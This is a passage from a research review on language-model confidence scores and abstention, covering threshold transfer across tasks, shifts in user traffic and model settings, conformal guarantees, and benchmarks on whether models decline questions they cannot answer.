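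The trained models still attempted far too many coding problems, 83% to 92% of them, when they could solve only 57% to 68%. Yet the smaller model's results after mathematics training imply that it could not have solved roughly 85% of the problems it handed over. It could identify some of the coding problems it would fail, but it underestimated how many there were. This is consistent with the ability to rank problems by difficulty transferring between tasks better than the scale of the confidence scores does.

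Training transferred better from science to mathematics than from mathematics to science. Training on science gave a macro-F1 of 0.78 to 0.79 on mathematics, compared with 0.80 from training on mathematics itself. After training on mathematics, the four-billion-parameter model scored 0.51 on science, compared with 0.64 after training on science and 0.42 with no training.

A good score on mixed tasks may also come from recognising the task. The mathematics test combined school problems, harder problems and competition problems, so a model could do well just by identifying which set a problem came from. Yang and colleagues checked this by shuffling each model's decisions among the problems within each set, which would not change the score of a model that responded only to the set. Macro-F1 fell by 3.4 to 9.6 percentage points, from original scores of 75% to 89%. The models' decisions therefore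 depended to some extent on the individual problem, but most of the score remained after shuffling.

The most useful question to ask a model about its own answer may also differ between tasks. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 38 tasks in eight areas, including coding, mathematics, translation and reading emotions. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, along with six other qualities such as its ability and the effort required. Effort was usually the best predictor of errors on reasoning tasks, while confidence and ability did better on recall tasks. On average, the best single rating for each model had an AUROC about 7 to 10 points higher than confidence did. A developer would gain less than this, because the comparison picks the best of seven ratings after the results are known.

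Even with the best rating for each kind of task, recall errors were easier to predict than errors in multi-step reasoning, and errors on questions with one right answer were easier to predict than errors on matters of judgement. On obscure facts, the scale may therefore be at its worst while the ranking is fairly good, as it was for GPT-5 on SimpleQA. The pattern did not hold for Gemini or for the small models in Wu and colleagues' study, which all ranked their factual answers less accurately than their mathematical ones.

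### One score with several thresholds

The results for and against transfer conflict less than they appear to. Failures are clearest when researchers reuse a threshold or compare confidence with accuracy, both of which depend on the scores' numerical values. In most successes, the scores rank answers better, or their values are better calibrated than those of an untrained model or a rival method. Together, the results support using one score on many tasks, after checking that it ranks answers well within each task, but not using one threshold for all of them.

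Model size doesn't clearly change this. Most of the evidence on both sides comes from open models with 1.7 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-5's fairly steady calibration suggests that larger models may do better, but GPT-6 Luna, which is a generation newer, was 91% confident on a legal test where every answer it gave was wrong because the right option was missing. The missing option made that test harder, though, and Luna is not OpenAI's strongest model.

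When a new task has no graded answers, a correction from a similar task can help. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted a correction to scores on one set of factual questions and applied it to others. Calibration error fell by an average of 13.9 points, while AUROC rose by only 0.2, so the scores matched actual accuracy more closely but were hardly any better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The correction worked less well when PopQA was one of the question sets.

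*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) finds that a correction from another task can even work better than one from the task itself, as long as the model errs in the same direction on both. Otherwise, the correction can make calibration worse. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), corrections from the school math problems in GSM8K improved calibration on GSM-Hard, a version with larger numbers, but corrections from GSM-Hard generally worsened calibration on GSM8K.

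Grading some answers from the new task is safer, and it may not take many. In *Lost in Translation*, thresholds set separately for each language with 50 graded answers gave 93.7% accuracy on new questions, against a target of 95%. Accuracy was 94.7% with 200 answers and 94.9% with 500. These thresholds lack the guarantee that supporters of the third view want, and translated exam questions are an easier case than a move from everyday tasks to obscure facts. But a developer with ten kinds of task would have to grade only 2,000 answers to have 200 for each.

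## Do real users resemble the sample used to set the threshold?

A threshold set using graded answers from a new task is reliable only for prompts like the graded ones. The statistical guarantees of the third view have the same limit because they assume that labelled and future prompts are exchangeable. A random sample of last month's traffic comes close to meeting this assumption for that month, but next month's prompts may differ. If a developer sets the threshold on a public benchmark, the assumption may not hold even for last month's traffic.

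### The mix of topics changes

Suppose the assistant declines only obscure facts, which gives it a risk of 10%. When the school year starts, the prompts it answers shift from 600 everyday tasks and 300 mathematics or coding prompts to 300 and 600. The assistant now gets 15 of the 300 everyday tasks wrong and 120 of the 600 mathematics or coding prompts. Its risk has risen to 15%, although the model and rule are the same. The answer rate is still 90%, so a developer who monitored only that would miss the increase.

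Real usage does change this much. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from OpenAI and several universities, classified a large sample of messages. Between July 2024 and July 2025, requests for information rose from 14% to 24% of usage, help with writing fell from 36% to 24%, and technical help fell from 12% to about 5%. The share of messages unrelated to work also rose, mostly because existing users changed their habits. So even a developer who kept sampling the same people would have needed new labels.

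Changes in the mix can also cancel out, so a large change in usage doesn't always break a pooled guarantee. Suppose an assistant gets 15% of information requests wrong, 20% of technical ones and 5% of everything else (these rates are invented). With the ChatGPT shares above, its overall error rate would be about 8.2% in both years, because the growth in information requests offsets the decline in technical ones.

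A sample from one assistant can also poorly represent how people use another. In its *Anthropic Economic Index report* of September 2025, Anthropic put computer and mathematical tasks at 36% of conversations on its Claude app and 44% of the traffic from businesses that build on its models. Chatterji and colleagues classed only about 4% of ChatGPT messages as programming. The two studies define their categories differently, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

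An older public collection, *WildChat* (2024), has yet another mix of requests. Zhao, Ren and colleagues gathered about a million conversations by giving free ChatGPT access to people who agreed to share their logs. About 62% of the prompts they classified were requests for help with writing, including fiction, and only about 6% were requests for facts. *WildChat* is useful because outsiders can read and grade real conversations, but its users were volunteers in 2023 and 2024. A threshold set on their prompts would be based on few of the questions that assistants most often get wrong.

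Difficulty can change even when the topic doesn't. Cheung and colleagues cut off each solution at the first suspicious step and keep the steps before it. They set a single threshold for arithmetic problems at four difficulty levels, aiming for errors in at most 5% of the kept portions. The error rate was 2.3% and 2.2% at the two easier levels, but 5.6% and 7.3% at the two harder ones. When they combined arithmetic with school word problems, the kept portion contained an error in 9.7% of solutions with ten or more steps. The average error rate was still close to the target, but it would have exceeded the target if users had moved on to harder problems.

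### Thresholds moved to a new dataset

Moving a threshold to another dataset is a harsher test. Cheung and colleagues trained their risk score and set its threshold on arithmetic expressions, then applied both to the word problems. The part they kept contained an error 14.8% of the time, nearly three times the 5% target. In the reverse direction, the error rate was 5.1%.

When each of the six datasets had its own labels, the error rate was between 4.3% and 5.1%, so the method was not at fault. But both the score and the threshold came from the wrong task, so it isn't clear how much harm the threshold did alone. The asymmetry fits the pattern that labels from an easy task do more harm on a hard task than labels from a hard task do on an easy one. Word problems had errors in 7.3% of their steps, compared with 3.4% for arithmetic. The 5.1% result has no guarantee either, and it might not recur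 with another pair of tasks.

Kotte applied thresholds set on one dataset to another in 16 runs with up to six models each. For finding names in text, the thresholds were moved from news to social media and from news to Wikipedia. For answering questions, they were moved from trivia questions to questions that people had typed into Google. The target risk was 10%, with risk defined as one minus the F1 score for the name-finding task. The fourth column gives the abstention floor.

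| Labels from | Applied to | Risk if the model answers everything | Least share to decline | Runs that missed the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Social media | 40–53% | 33–48% | 5 of 6 |
| News | Wikipedia | 43–63% | 37–59% | 5 of 6 |
| Trivia | Google questions | 75–84% | 72–82% | 4 of 4 |

The thresholds missed the target in 14 of 16 runs, and in the other two the model answered almost nothing. The change of dataset only partly explains this failure. The models were so inaccurate on the new datasets that even labels from those datasets would rarely have produced a usable threshold. On the Google questions, Kotte could not certify any threshold even for a 20% target with that dataset's own labels. With a representative sample, the developer would have known not to deploy the assistant there, but the old threshold let wrong answers through without revealing the problem.

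Kotte's milder tests are closer to what happens to an assistant over time. One used the first 60% of each dataset for labels and the rest for testing, so the news articles in the test were later than the labelled ones. Fixed thresholds missed their targets in 15 of 25 cases. In another, Kotte made the highest-risk examples up to three times as common in the test data, and the share of missed targets rose from 8% to 56%. Both results come from what Kotte calls the original run, which may have used the early code without the stopping rule, so some of these thresholds may have been bad from the start.

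Removing doubtful claims from long answers has the same weakness. Chen and colleagues tested this method on biographies, mathematics problems and search questions, and found that its guarantee did not hold under distribution shift or when they added distractors. They conclude that the labelled data must closely match the conditions of use.

### Many prompts from one person

People also send prompts in clusters. The roughly one million *WildChat* conversations came from about 200,000 users, an average of about five each, and about 41% had more than one turn. Someone restoring an old car may ask 20 questions about the same carburettor, and if the model misidentifies the engine, it may get most of them wrong.

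A labelled sample is less informative when its answers come in clusters, such as several from the same user. Suppose a developer grades 1,000 answers, 20 from each of 50 users, and the correlation between errors for the same user is 0.3. Survey statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.3, or 6.7, so these answers are only as informative as about 149 independent ones. If 6% are wrong, the standard error is about two percentage points instead of 0.75. A program that treated all 1,000 as independent could easily certify a threshold that the evidence doesn't support.

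The developer can avoid this by sampling users first and then grading one random prompt from each. The guarantee would then hold for a random prompt from a random user, so someone who asks one question a year would count as much as someone who asks thousands. A developer who cares about the average prompt would have to weight each user by how many prompts they send, and a few heavy users could then dominate the result.

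Later turns in a conversation are harder to sample representatively because they depend on the assistant's earlier answers. If the assistant invents a deputy mayor, the user may ask when he was born and which party he belonged to. If the assistant had declined, the user would have asked something else or left. The threshold therefore affects which prompts the assistant receives. Logs from an assistant that answered everything contain follow-up questions that a more cautious assistant would not receive, so even a random sample of those logs would not represent the cautious assistant's traffic.

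Earlier errors can also affect later answers directly. Cheung and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B arithmetic problems that a model from the same family had already answered incorrectly. When Llama saw the full flawed solution, it repeated the wrong answer 74.3% of the time, compared with 12.8% when it saw only the question. On school word problems, the figures were 31.1% and 8.1%. The study tested single corrections by one small model, not conversations, but the results suggest that the chance of a correct answer to the same question can be very different on the fifth turn than on the first.

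One way to restore exchangeability is to treat each conversation as a single example. Cheung and colleagues do the equivalent for mathematics by treating each solution as one example, whose steps can depend on one another in any way. For an assistant, the developer would then have to limit the share of conversations that contain an error, rather than the share of answers that are wrong. If each answer had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a conversation with ten answers would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one error. Allowing errors in 10% of conversations would therefore be far stricter than allowing errors in 10% of answers, and graders would have to read whole conversations. Old logs would also still be a problem, since a new threshold would lead to different conversations.

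### The model or its settings change

A guarantee can also fail when the users and their questions stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, looked at two settings that companies change for practical reasons. Quantization stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory, and temperature controls how extreme the model's probabilities are.

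Suppose a model scores two options and gives the wrong one the higher score. At a temperature of 2, the scores become probabilities of 0.73 for the wrong option and 0.27 for the right one. At a temperature of 0.5, the same scores become 0.98 and 0.02. A conformal method that keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2 would include the right answer at a temperature of 2 but exclude it at 0.5. An assistant with a confidence threshold of 0.9 would decline at a temperature of 2 but give the wrong answer at 0.5.

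Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight small models on four sets of questions with fixed answer options, using three levels of precision and four temperatures. Their method keeps a set of options for each question, and they wanted that set to contain the right answer 90% of the time. In their main example, the models answered questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark, at four-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5. When the labelled sample used to set the threshold came from the same settings, the set contained the right answer 90.2% of the time. When the sample came from one of the other 11 combinations of precision and temperature, this fell to 63.9% on average and 50.8% in the worst case.

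This example is one of the more extreme. On other combinations of model and dataset, the same kind of change did little harm or even made the sets too cautious. The failures occurred mostly at low temperatures, and low precision made them worse. The study also measures whether a set of options contains the right answer, not how often an assistant that declines doubtful questions gets the rest wrong. Still, the two-option example shows how the same change could make a confidence threshold fail.

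This is one of the easier failures to prevent. A developer can keep the settings fixed, or record them with the threshold and update both together. If the settings must vary, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest finding a threshold for each combination and always using the most cautious one, which preserves the guarantee for all of those combinations. For questions with known answers, this requires no new human labels, because a program can rerun the model and grade its answers. Open-ended answers would differ each time, so people might have to grade them again.

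Replacing the model is a bigger change because it alters the answers as well as the scores. A more accurate model would usually make an old threshold safer, but not if its confidence rose more than its accuracy.

### Grades are scarce and selective

Developers could correct for many of these changes if they learned promptly which answers were wrong. The easiest feedback to collect is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but the users who click are not a random sample. Suppose 90 of 900 answers are wrong, and users rate 10% of the wrong answers but only 2% of the right ones. The developer receives about 25 ratings, nine of them for wrong answers, so the error rate appears to be 36% instead of 10%. If users fail to notice most errors, the ratings understate the error rate instead.

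The bias also varies by task, since people notice a broken script much sooner than an invented name. An assistant that used this feedback to adjust a separate threshold for each task could become stricter about code and more lenient about obscure facts, where it should be stricter.

When the assistant declines a question, the developer gets no feedback on the withheld answer. The developer may see that the assistant declined 100 questions, but not that 30 of the answers would have been right. If the model improves on obscure facts, the logs will not show it. To find out, the developer must either have withheld answers graded or let the assistant show a few at random and accept the extra errors.

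Kotte makes the stronger claim that no method can guarantee a limit on the risk of the answers it gives under arbitrary shift if it learns only from answered prompts. In the proof, an adversary makes the first answer shown wrong, so the error rate is immediately 100%. But this adversary would also defeat a method that received grades for declined prompts, because the first answer is graded only after the user has seen it. The proof therefore doesn't show that missing feedback is the problem, though grades for declined prompts are clearly useful in practice.

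Kotte's experiments support the more modest claim. A monitor that received grades for every prompt, including declined ones, did not exceed the 10% target on any of the 16 transfers where fixed thresholds had done badly. It stayed within the target by declining whenever it could not certify a threshold from the results so far. On easier data, it answered 65% to 97% of prompts, although the target for one of the two datasets was 40%. Grading every prompt is realistic when a program can check the answers, but not for most of what people ask an assistant.

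Kotte also reports that updating the threshold after each result, as some supporters of the fourth view propose, missed the target in 14 of the 16 runs at all seven step sizes tried. This would be important evidence, but the printed update rule appears to be backwards. The assistant answers when its confidence is at or above the threshold, so a wrong answer should raise the threshold. With a 10% target and a step size of 0.01, Kotte's rule lowers it by 0.009 after a wrong answer and raises it by 0.001 after a right answer or an abstention. The appendix gives the same rule twice, in the algorithm and in a theorem about the "implemented update".

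The results look like those of a threshold that keeps moving toward one extreme or the other. In eight of the 16 runs, the assistant declined no more than 10% of prompts, while 43% to 73% of its output was wrong by Kotte's measure. In five others, it declined at least 75%. But Kotte reports that updating reduced missed targets from 15 of 25 to one in the test on later data, which would be surprising if the code had the same mistake. The mistake may be only in the description. Without knowing whether the code is also wrong, it would be unwise to treat the 14 failures as evidence against adaptive thresholds. Even a correct rule would have had to decline at least a third of the prompts in every run to meet the target.

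### Users react to being declined

A user who gets "I don't know" may ask again in different words. If the assistant declines each wording 80% of the time, independently, the chance that it declines five in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A user who tries up to five wordings therefore gets an answer about 67% of the time, even though the assistant answers only 20% of individual prompts.

Repeated attempts can also make the answers less reliable. Suppose 100 people each ask about a different obscure fact, and the model can answer 30 of the questions correctly. Its answers to those 30 pass the threshold 60% of the time, and its wrong answers to the other 70 pass 3% of the time. The table shows what happens if everyone rewords their question until they get an answer or have tried five times.

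| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one attempt | 18.0 | 2.1 | 10% |
| After up to five attempts | 29.7 | 9.9 | 25% |

On first attempts, the model still answers about 20% of questions, and 10% of those answers are wrong. But people whose questions it can answer soon get an answer and stop asking, so later attempts come mostly from people whose questions it can't answer. Each of those attempts is another chance for the model to give a wrong answer. A threshold certified on first attempts would meet a target of about 10%, yet a quarter of the people who eventually got an answer would have a wrong one.

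The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which is probably too pessimistic. If a model gives the same false name with high confidence every time, or has low confidence every time, rewording makes no difference. An assistant could also detect a repeated question and reuse its earlier decision, but it would have to tell a rewording from a question that adds useful information, such as the name of the town.

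Repeated attempts also change the mix of prompts. If the assistant has an 80% chance of declining each attempt and people give up after five, the average person asking about an obscure fact sends 3.4 prompts instead of one. The 100 prompts about obscure facts become about 336, and their share of traffic rises from 10% to 27%. A developer who drew the next labelled sample from these logs would get a much harder set of prompts and might set a stricter threshold, which would cause still more rewording.

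Users might also stop asking about local history if they learned that the assistant never answers those questions. The remaining prompts would be easier, so the measured answer rate would rise even though the assistant hadn't improved. In both reactions, the threshold affects the data used to judge it, which doesn't happen in a benchmark with a fixed list of questions.

### How far a guarantee can fall

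Supporters of conformal methods have a good reply to the complaint that exchangeability never holds exactly. Barber, Candès and colleagues show in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* that a small departure from the assumption does only limited damage. For a method that aims to include the right answer with probability 1 − α, they prove that

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ),

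where wᵢ is the share of the total weight that the method puts on labelled example i. The term dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of the scores changes if that example and the new one trade places. It is a total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. When the examples are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the usual guarantee returns.

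The formula also shows why giving recent labels more weight can help. Suppose a developer has equal numbers of labels from each of the past ten weeks, and the distance is 0.01 for last week's labels, 0.02 for the week before, and so on up to 0.10. With equal weights, the average distance is 0.055, so a 90% guarantee falls to 84.5%. If the developer uses only the last three weeks, the average distance is 0.02 and the guarantee is 88%. However, the threshold then varies more from sample to sample because it is based on 70% fewer labels. The developer must choose the weights without looking at the scores.

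The bound is a worst case, so the actual increase in wrong answers can be much smaller. When everyday tasks swap shares with mathematics or coding prompts, the total variation distance between the old and new mixes is 0.3, so under any fixed rule the share of all prompts answered wrongly could rise by up to 30 percentage points. In the example, it rises by 4.5 points, from 9% to 13.5%.

To use the bound, though, a developer needs to estimate the distance, which is very hard for a general-purpose assistant. One approach is to train a program to tell old prompts from new ones. In the swapped mix, the best possible program would label everyday tasks as old and mathematics or coding prompts as new, and guess at random on obscure facts. It would be right 65% of the time on equal numbers of old and new prompts, and doubling the excess over 50% gives the distance of 0.3. But a real program may miss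 differences that a better one would find, so its accuracy gives only a lower limit on the distance, and the guarantee needs an upper limit.

The distance between prompts can also be large when nothing that affects the answers has changed. If every new prompt mentioned this month's date, a program could tell them all from the old ones, and the distance would be 1. A bound based on that distance would allow any error rate, even if the date had no effect on the answers. Barber and colleagues partly avoid this by comparing scores instead of prompts. But a conformal score depends on the right answer, so a developer can't compare the old scores with the new ones without grading answers to new users' prompts.

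A developer can watch for sudden changes in confidence scores without grading any answers. This would probably catch the change in temperature that turned 0.73 into 0.98, but it would miss a new topic on which the model was as confident as before and wrong more often. To catch that, the developer has to keep grading a random sample of current answers. With enough of those grades, it makes more sense to reset the threshold than to calculate how much the old guarantee might have weakened.

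## Do models decline on the right questions and follow a stated threshold?

Resetting an outside threshold requires a steady supply of graded answers. Supporters of the first view would avoid much of that work by letting the model decide, since it can judge each new prompt individually. This works only if the model declines the right questions and becomes more cautious when errors have worse consequences. A high abstention rate is not evidence of either ability.

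Moon gave OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, 200 obscure factual questions and told it to abstain if its chance of being right was below 75%. It declined 88% of them, but all 24 answers it gave were wrong. Without the instruction, it had answered about 12 of the 200 correctly.

### Questions that have no answer

It is easier to tell whether a model declines the right questions when nobody could answer them as asked. AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues, contains more than 35,000 such questions across 20 datasets. The team made some by deleting everything except the final question from a mathematics problem, which might leave only "How many cards does he have now?"

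The study tested 20 models and mainly measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on one set of medical questions. Model size made little difference, since Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had similar average recall.

The team compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models from which their developers had built them. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they abstained less even on mathematics, the subject their reasoning training had emphasised. When s1.1 had more room to reason, it solved more of the answerable problems but abstained no more often on the unanswerable ones, and sometimes less often. Its reasoning often included doubts that its final answer left out.

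The 24% figure is weak evidence about today's assistants because it comes from two open models released in early 2025. Even then, varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. More recently, Fan and colleagues found that extended reasoning made GPT-5.2 decline more often on obscure items.

The finding about size may not hold generally either. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, including the newer Qwen 3.5, on three sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. Within each model family, the larger model was generally better at telling which questions were answerable. On average, the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. The rate ranged from 11% for the larger Qwen to 41% for the smaller Gemma.

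### Eight current models on Arctic science

Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, tested much stronger models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Astra. They wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from findings in Arctic research papers. Each question had four substantive options and a fifth, "I abstain from answering". One version included the right answer among the four, and the other replaced it with a wrong one, so that abstaining was the only correct choice. Every model answered both versions three times at high reasoning effort.

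The last column of the table, calculated from the published rates, gives the approximate share of a model's answers that were right when the right option was available.

| Model | Abstained, right option present | Abstained, right option removed | Answers right when option present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 68% |
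| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 60% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 58% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 52% |

Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention in the first version as false because a valid answer was available, which is too harsh on a model that didn't know it. Out of 100 questions, Astra answered 37 and got about 34 right, while Sol answered all 100 and got about 58 right. If a right answer earns one point and an error loses three, Astra scores about 25 and Sol about −70. Astra is the only one of the eight models that scores above zero this way. But if Astra knows at least as much about the Arctic as Sol, it withheld 24 or more answers it would have gotten right.

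Removing the right option raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average, and the change was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable. This is worse than the high abstention rates. Astra had been right on about 34 questions in 100, but it abstained on only 11 more when the right option was removed. On most of the other 23, it presumably chose a wrong option. Sol had been right on 58 and abstained on two more.

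The wrong options may explain part of this. A language model wrote them by altering a number, a category or the scope of the true finding. Someone who remembers that sea ice shrank by "about 12%" might reasonably pick 11% if 12% is missing. No expert checked the questions, so some options marked wrong may be defensible. But Demir found a similar result with court opinions, where GPT-6 Luna usually picked a ruling even when no option was correct.

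### Small changes in wording

A model's answer rate can depend heavily on how the prompt mentions abstention. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models questions from PopQA, then added an instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The share of questions answered fell from nearly 100% to 70% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from 97% to 29% for GPT-5 mini, and from 96% to 0.2% for Llama 3 8B.

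Zong and colleagues had the models give a best guess after each abstention to see what answers they had withheld. With the "I don't know" instruction, GPT-5 mini declined 88% of the questions it would have got wrong, but also 53% of those it would have got right. It did better with the researchers' own prompt, which asks for a confidence score, states the points for each outcome, and adds five principles such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. With that prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions, declining 64% of those it would have got wrong and only 19% of those it would have got right.

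An external threshold on the model's stated confidence did slightly better than this prompt for GPT-5 mini at the same answer rate, but worse for the other two models. For Llama, the threshold withheld 36% of the right answers, while the prompt withheld 20% and caught more errors. A model's own decision about whether to answer can therefore beat a threshold when the only available confidence score is poor.

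With the same points at stake, the principles alone lowered GPT-5 mini's answer rate from 68% to 56%. The extra abstentions were fairly well chosen, since errors fell from 42% to 36% of the answers given. But such a large effect from a reminder to be truthful is inconvenient for a developer who wants a particular level of caution.

Moon tested wording more systematically on 12 checkpoints, which are versions of four small open models saved at different stages of training. Each received 500 questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, and an open rubric that gave 0.75 points for abstaining. On average, the checkpoints abstained on 20% of the questions, and on 91% when Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'".

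Other wordings of the same rule led to abstention rates between 9% and 35%. Telling the models to say "I don't know" if they did not know, without mentioning a threshold, led to a rate of 55%. The "I abstain" line both names a way to decline and restricts the form of the reply, so either could have caused the jump. Naming a way to decline seems the more likely cause, because a request to keep replies short reduced abstention to 9%.

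### Raising the threshold

With the wording fixed, a model that follows the rule should decline more questions as the threshold rises. For Moon's checkpoints, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 instead lowered average abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the "I abstain" line and by 5.5 points without it. The table shows the abstention rates for the average checkpoint and for some of the other models in the study.

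| Model | Rule only, t = 0.5 | Rule only, t = 0.9 | With "I abstain", t = 0.5 | With "I abstain", t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 checkpoints | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B, final version | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 59% | 88% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |
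| OLMo 2 32B | 40% | 37% | 97% | 98% |

An average can hide decisions that cancel out, so Moon also followed each question across five thresholds. A model that declines a question at t = 0.5 should also decline it at t = 0.9, unless stating a different threshold changes its confidence in the answer. But an average of 13.5% of questions had at least one such reversal, and 40% did for the final version of OLMo 3. Some of these reversals may be noise, but OLMo 3 had too many to be applying a consistent rule.

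OLMo 3's reported confidence does not justify its flat rate under the "I abstain" line. A flat rate would be defensible if a model rated nearly all its answers less than 50% likely to be right, since it should then decline them at every threshold above that. But when Moon asked OLMo 3 how sure it was of its answers, it reported at least 90% confidence in 93% of them, which would have meant answering nearly everything. It instead declined 483 of the 500 questions at t = 0.5. Declining most of those was still sensible, because only 32% of its answers to them would have been right.

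Under the "I abstain" line, the checkpoints answered only 7% of the questions at t = 0.5 but got 82% of those right, compared with 47% if they answered everything. Choosing the same number of answers by P(True) was not clearly better. The models' main problem was declining too often for the stakes. With an outside threshold on recalibrated P(True), they answered 46% of the questions at t = 0.5, got 71% of those right, and earned a clearly higher score. At t = 0.75, the difference was too small to tell the methods apart. The comparison also favours the threshold, because Moon recalibrated the scores on graded answers to the same set of questions.

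Moon's paper is a single-author preprint covering only short factual questions and open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Larger commercial models do respond to a stated threshold. All four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA study declined more as the threshold t rose, though still not often enough at 0.75 or 0.9. Moon also cites an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o declined more as the threshold rose, but already declined to answer 47% of questions when told to answer if it was at least 10% sure.

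In tests by Zong and colleagues, GPT-5 mini responded more to how attractive abstaining sounded than to the expected score. They first offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, which makes answering worthwhile above 70% confidence. The model declined 48% of the questions it would have got wrong. When they changed the penalty for an error to −100, which raises the break-even point to 99.4%, it declined 47%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 points increased the share to 78%. No answer could be worth giving at that reward, but GPT-5 mini still answered 68% of the questions it would have got right.

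### Supplying the probability

A model might ignore a threshold because it can't estimate its chance of being right, or because it doesn't compare that chance with the threshold. Moon tried to separate these explanations by supplying the probability. The prompt contained a question, the model's own earlier answer, a stated probability that the answer was correct (for example, 70%), and the scoring rule. The model then had to choose between giving the answer and abstaining.

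At 70%, the model should give the answer if t is 0.5 and abstain if t is 0.9. The same is true at 60%, 80% and 85%. At 20% or 40% it should abstain under both thresholds, and at 95% it should answer under both. Moon's measure is

responsiveness = (average fall in the chance of answering at 60%, 70%, 80% and 85%) − (average fall at 20%, 40% and 95%),

where each fall is the change from t = 0.5 to t = 0.9. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The second term prevents a model from scoring well just by becoming more reluctant to answer anything.

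The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037, partly because the measure is demanding. A model with the right thresholds but a gradual response would score only about 0.22. OLMo 3 moved in the right direction, becoming more likely to answer than to abstain at a supplied probability of 55% when t was 0.5 and 68% when t was 0.9. Tulu 3 moved slightly in the wrong direction.

The test is imperfect because a model can doubt the probability it receives. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, another of the four models, gave about as much weight to their own assessment of the answer as to the supplied number. When Moon removed the question and answer and described only an unnamed quiz question, average responsiveness rose to 0.18, and the Tulu 3 checkpoints scored between 0.30 and 0.51. These models can evidently do some of the comparison in the abstract but mostly fail to do it when given a real answer.

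Passing the test doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 0.31, yet raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed their abstention on ordinary questions by only about three points. They could partly apply the rule when given the probability, but hardly used the rule otherwise.

### Training on several thresholds

Supporters of the first view can fairly reply that nobody had trained these models to follow a threshold. Moon therefore fine-tuned OLMo 3 on about 2,300 TriviaQA questions to answer when its recalibrated P(True) score exceeded the stated threshold, either 0.5 or 0.9, and to say "I don't know" otherwise.

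The model answered 31% of the test questions at a threshold of 0.5 and almost none at 0.9. At 0.3, which it had not seen in training, it answered 17%, although the lower threshold should have made it answer more. A version trained on four thresholds followed the threshold better, answering 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. It almost never reversed itself, and at two thresholds it had not seen, 0.4 and 0.6, it scored higher than it would have by declining every question. This is one training run, but it suggests that the rigid answer rates of models trained with a single reward can be avoided.

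The trained caution was fragile, though. When the request "Keep your reply to a few words" came before the question, both versions answered about 93% of the questions at a threshold of 0.75, compared with 5% or fewer without it. Users often ask general assistants for short replies. A threshold applied outside the model would not be affected in this way, because the model would no longer decide whether to answer, but a change in the prompt could still alter the answer or its score.

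### Doubt inside the model

Studies of models' internal workings suggest that some bad decisions are not due to a lack of knowledge. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five open reasoning models 1,000 flawed mathematics problems. One required evaluating an expression containing the undefined symbol ⊗. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but most did so less than half the time. Some invented the missing facts. Others repeated the same reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit.

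The team trained a probe to tell flawed problems from sound ones. Its accuracy rose as the reasoning went on, and by the end it exceeded 80% for most of the models. The problems were synthetic, so the probe might partly detect signs of editing, but that would not easily explain why it improved during the reasoning. The models' behaviour also suggests that they recognised the flaws. When the researchers interrupted models that were stuck in repetitive reasoning and asked for an answer immediately, the models correctly said "I don't know" at some point in more than half of these cases.

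The researchers then used the probe to monitor the models' reasoning and prompt them to consider abstaining when it flagged a problem as likely flawed. On a set of flawed problems, the weakest model's abstention rate rose from 17% to 61%, and the strongest model's rose from 54% to 78%. Accuracy on sound problems fell by only one or two percentage points. This is good evidence that the models had usable information about the flaws but were not acting on it.

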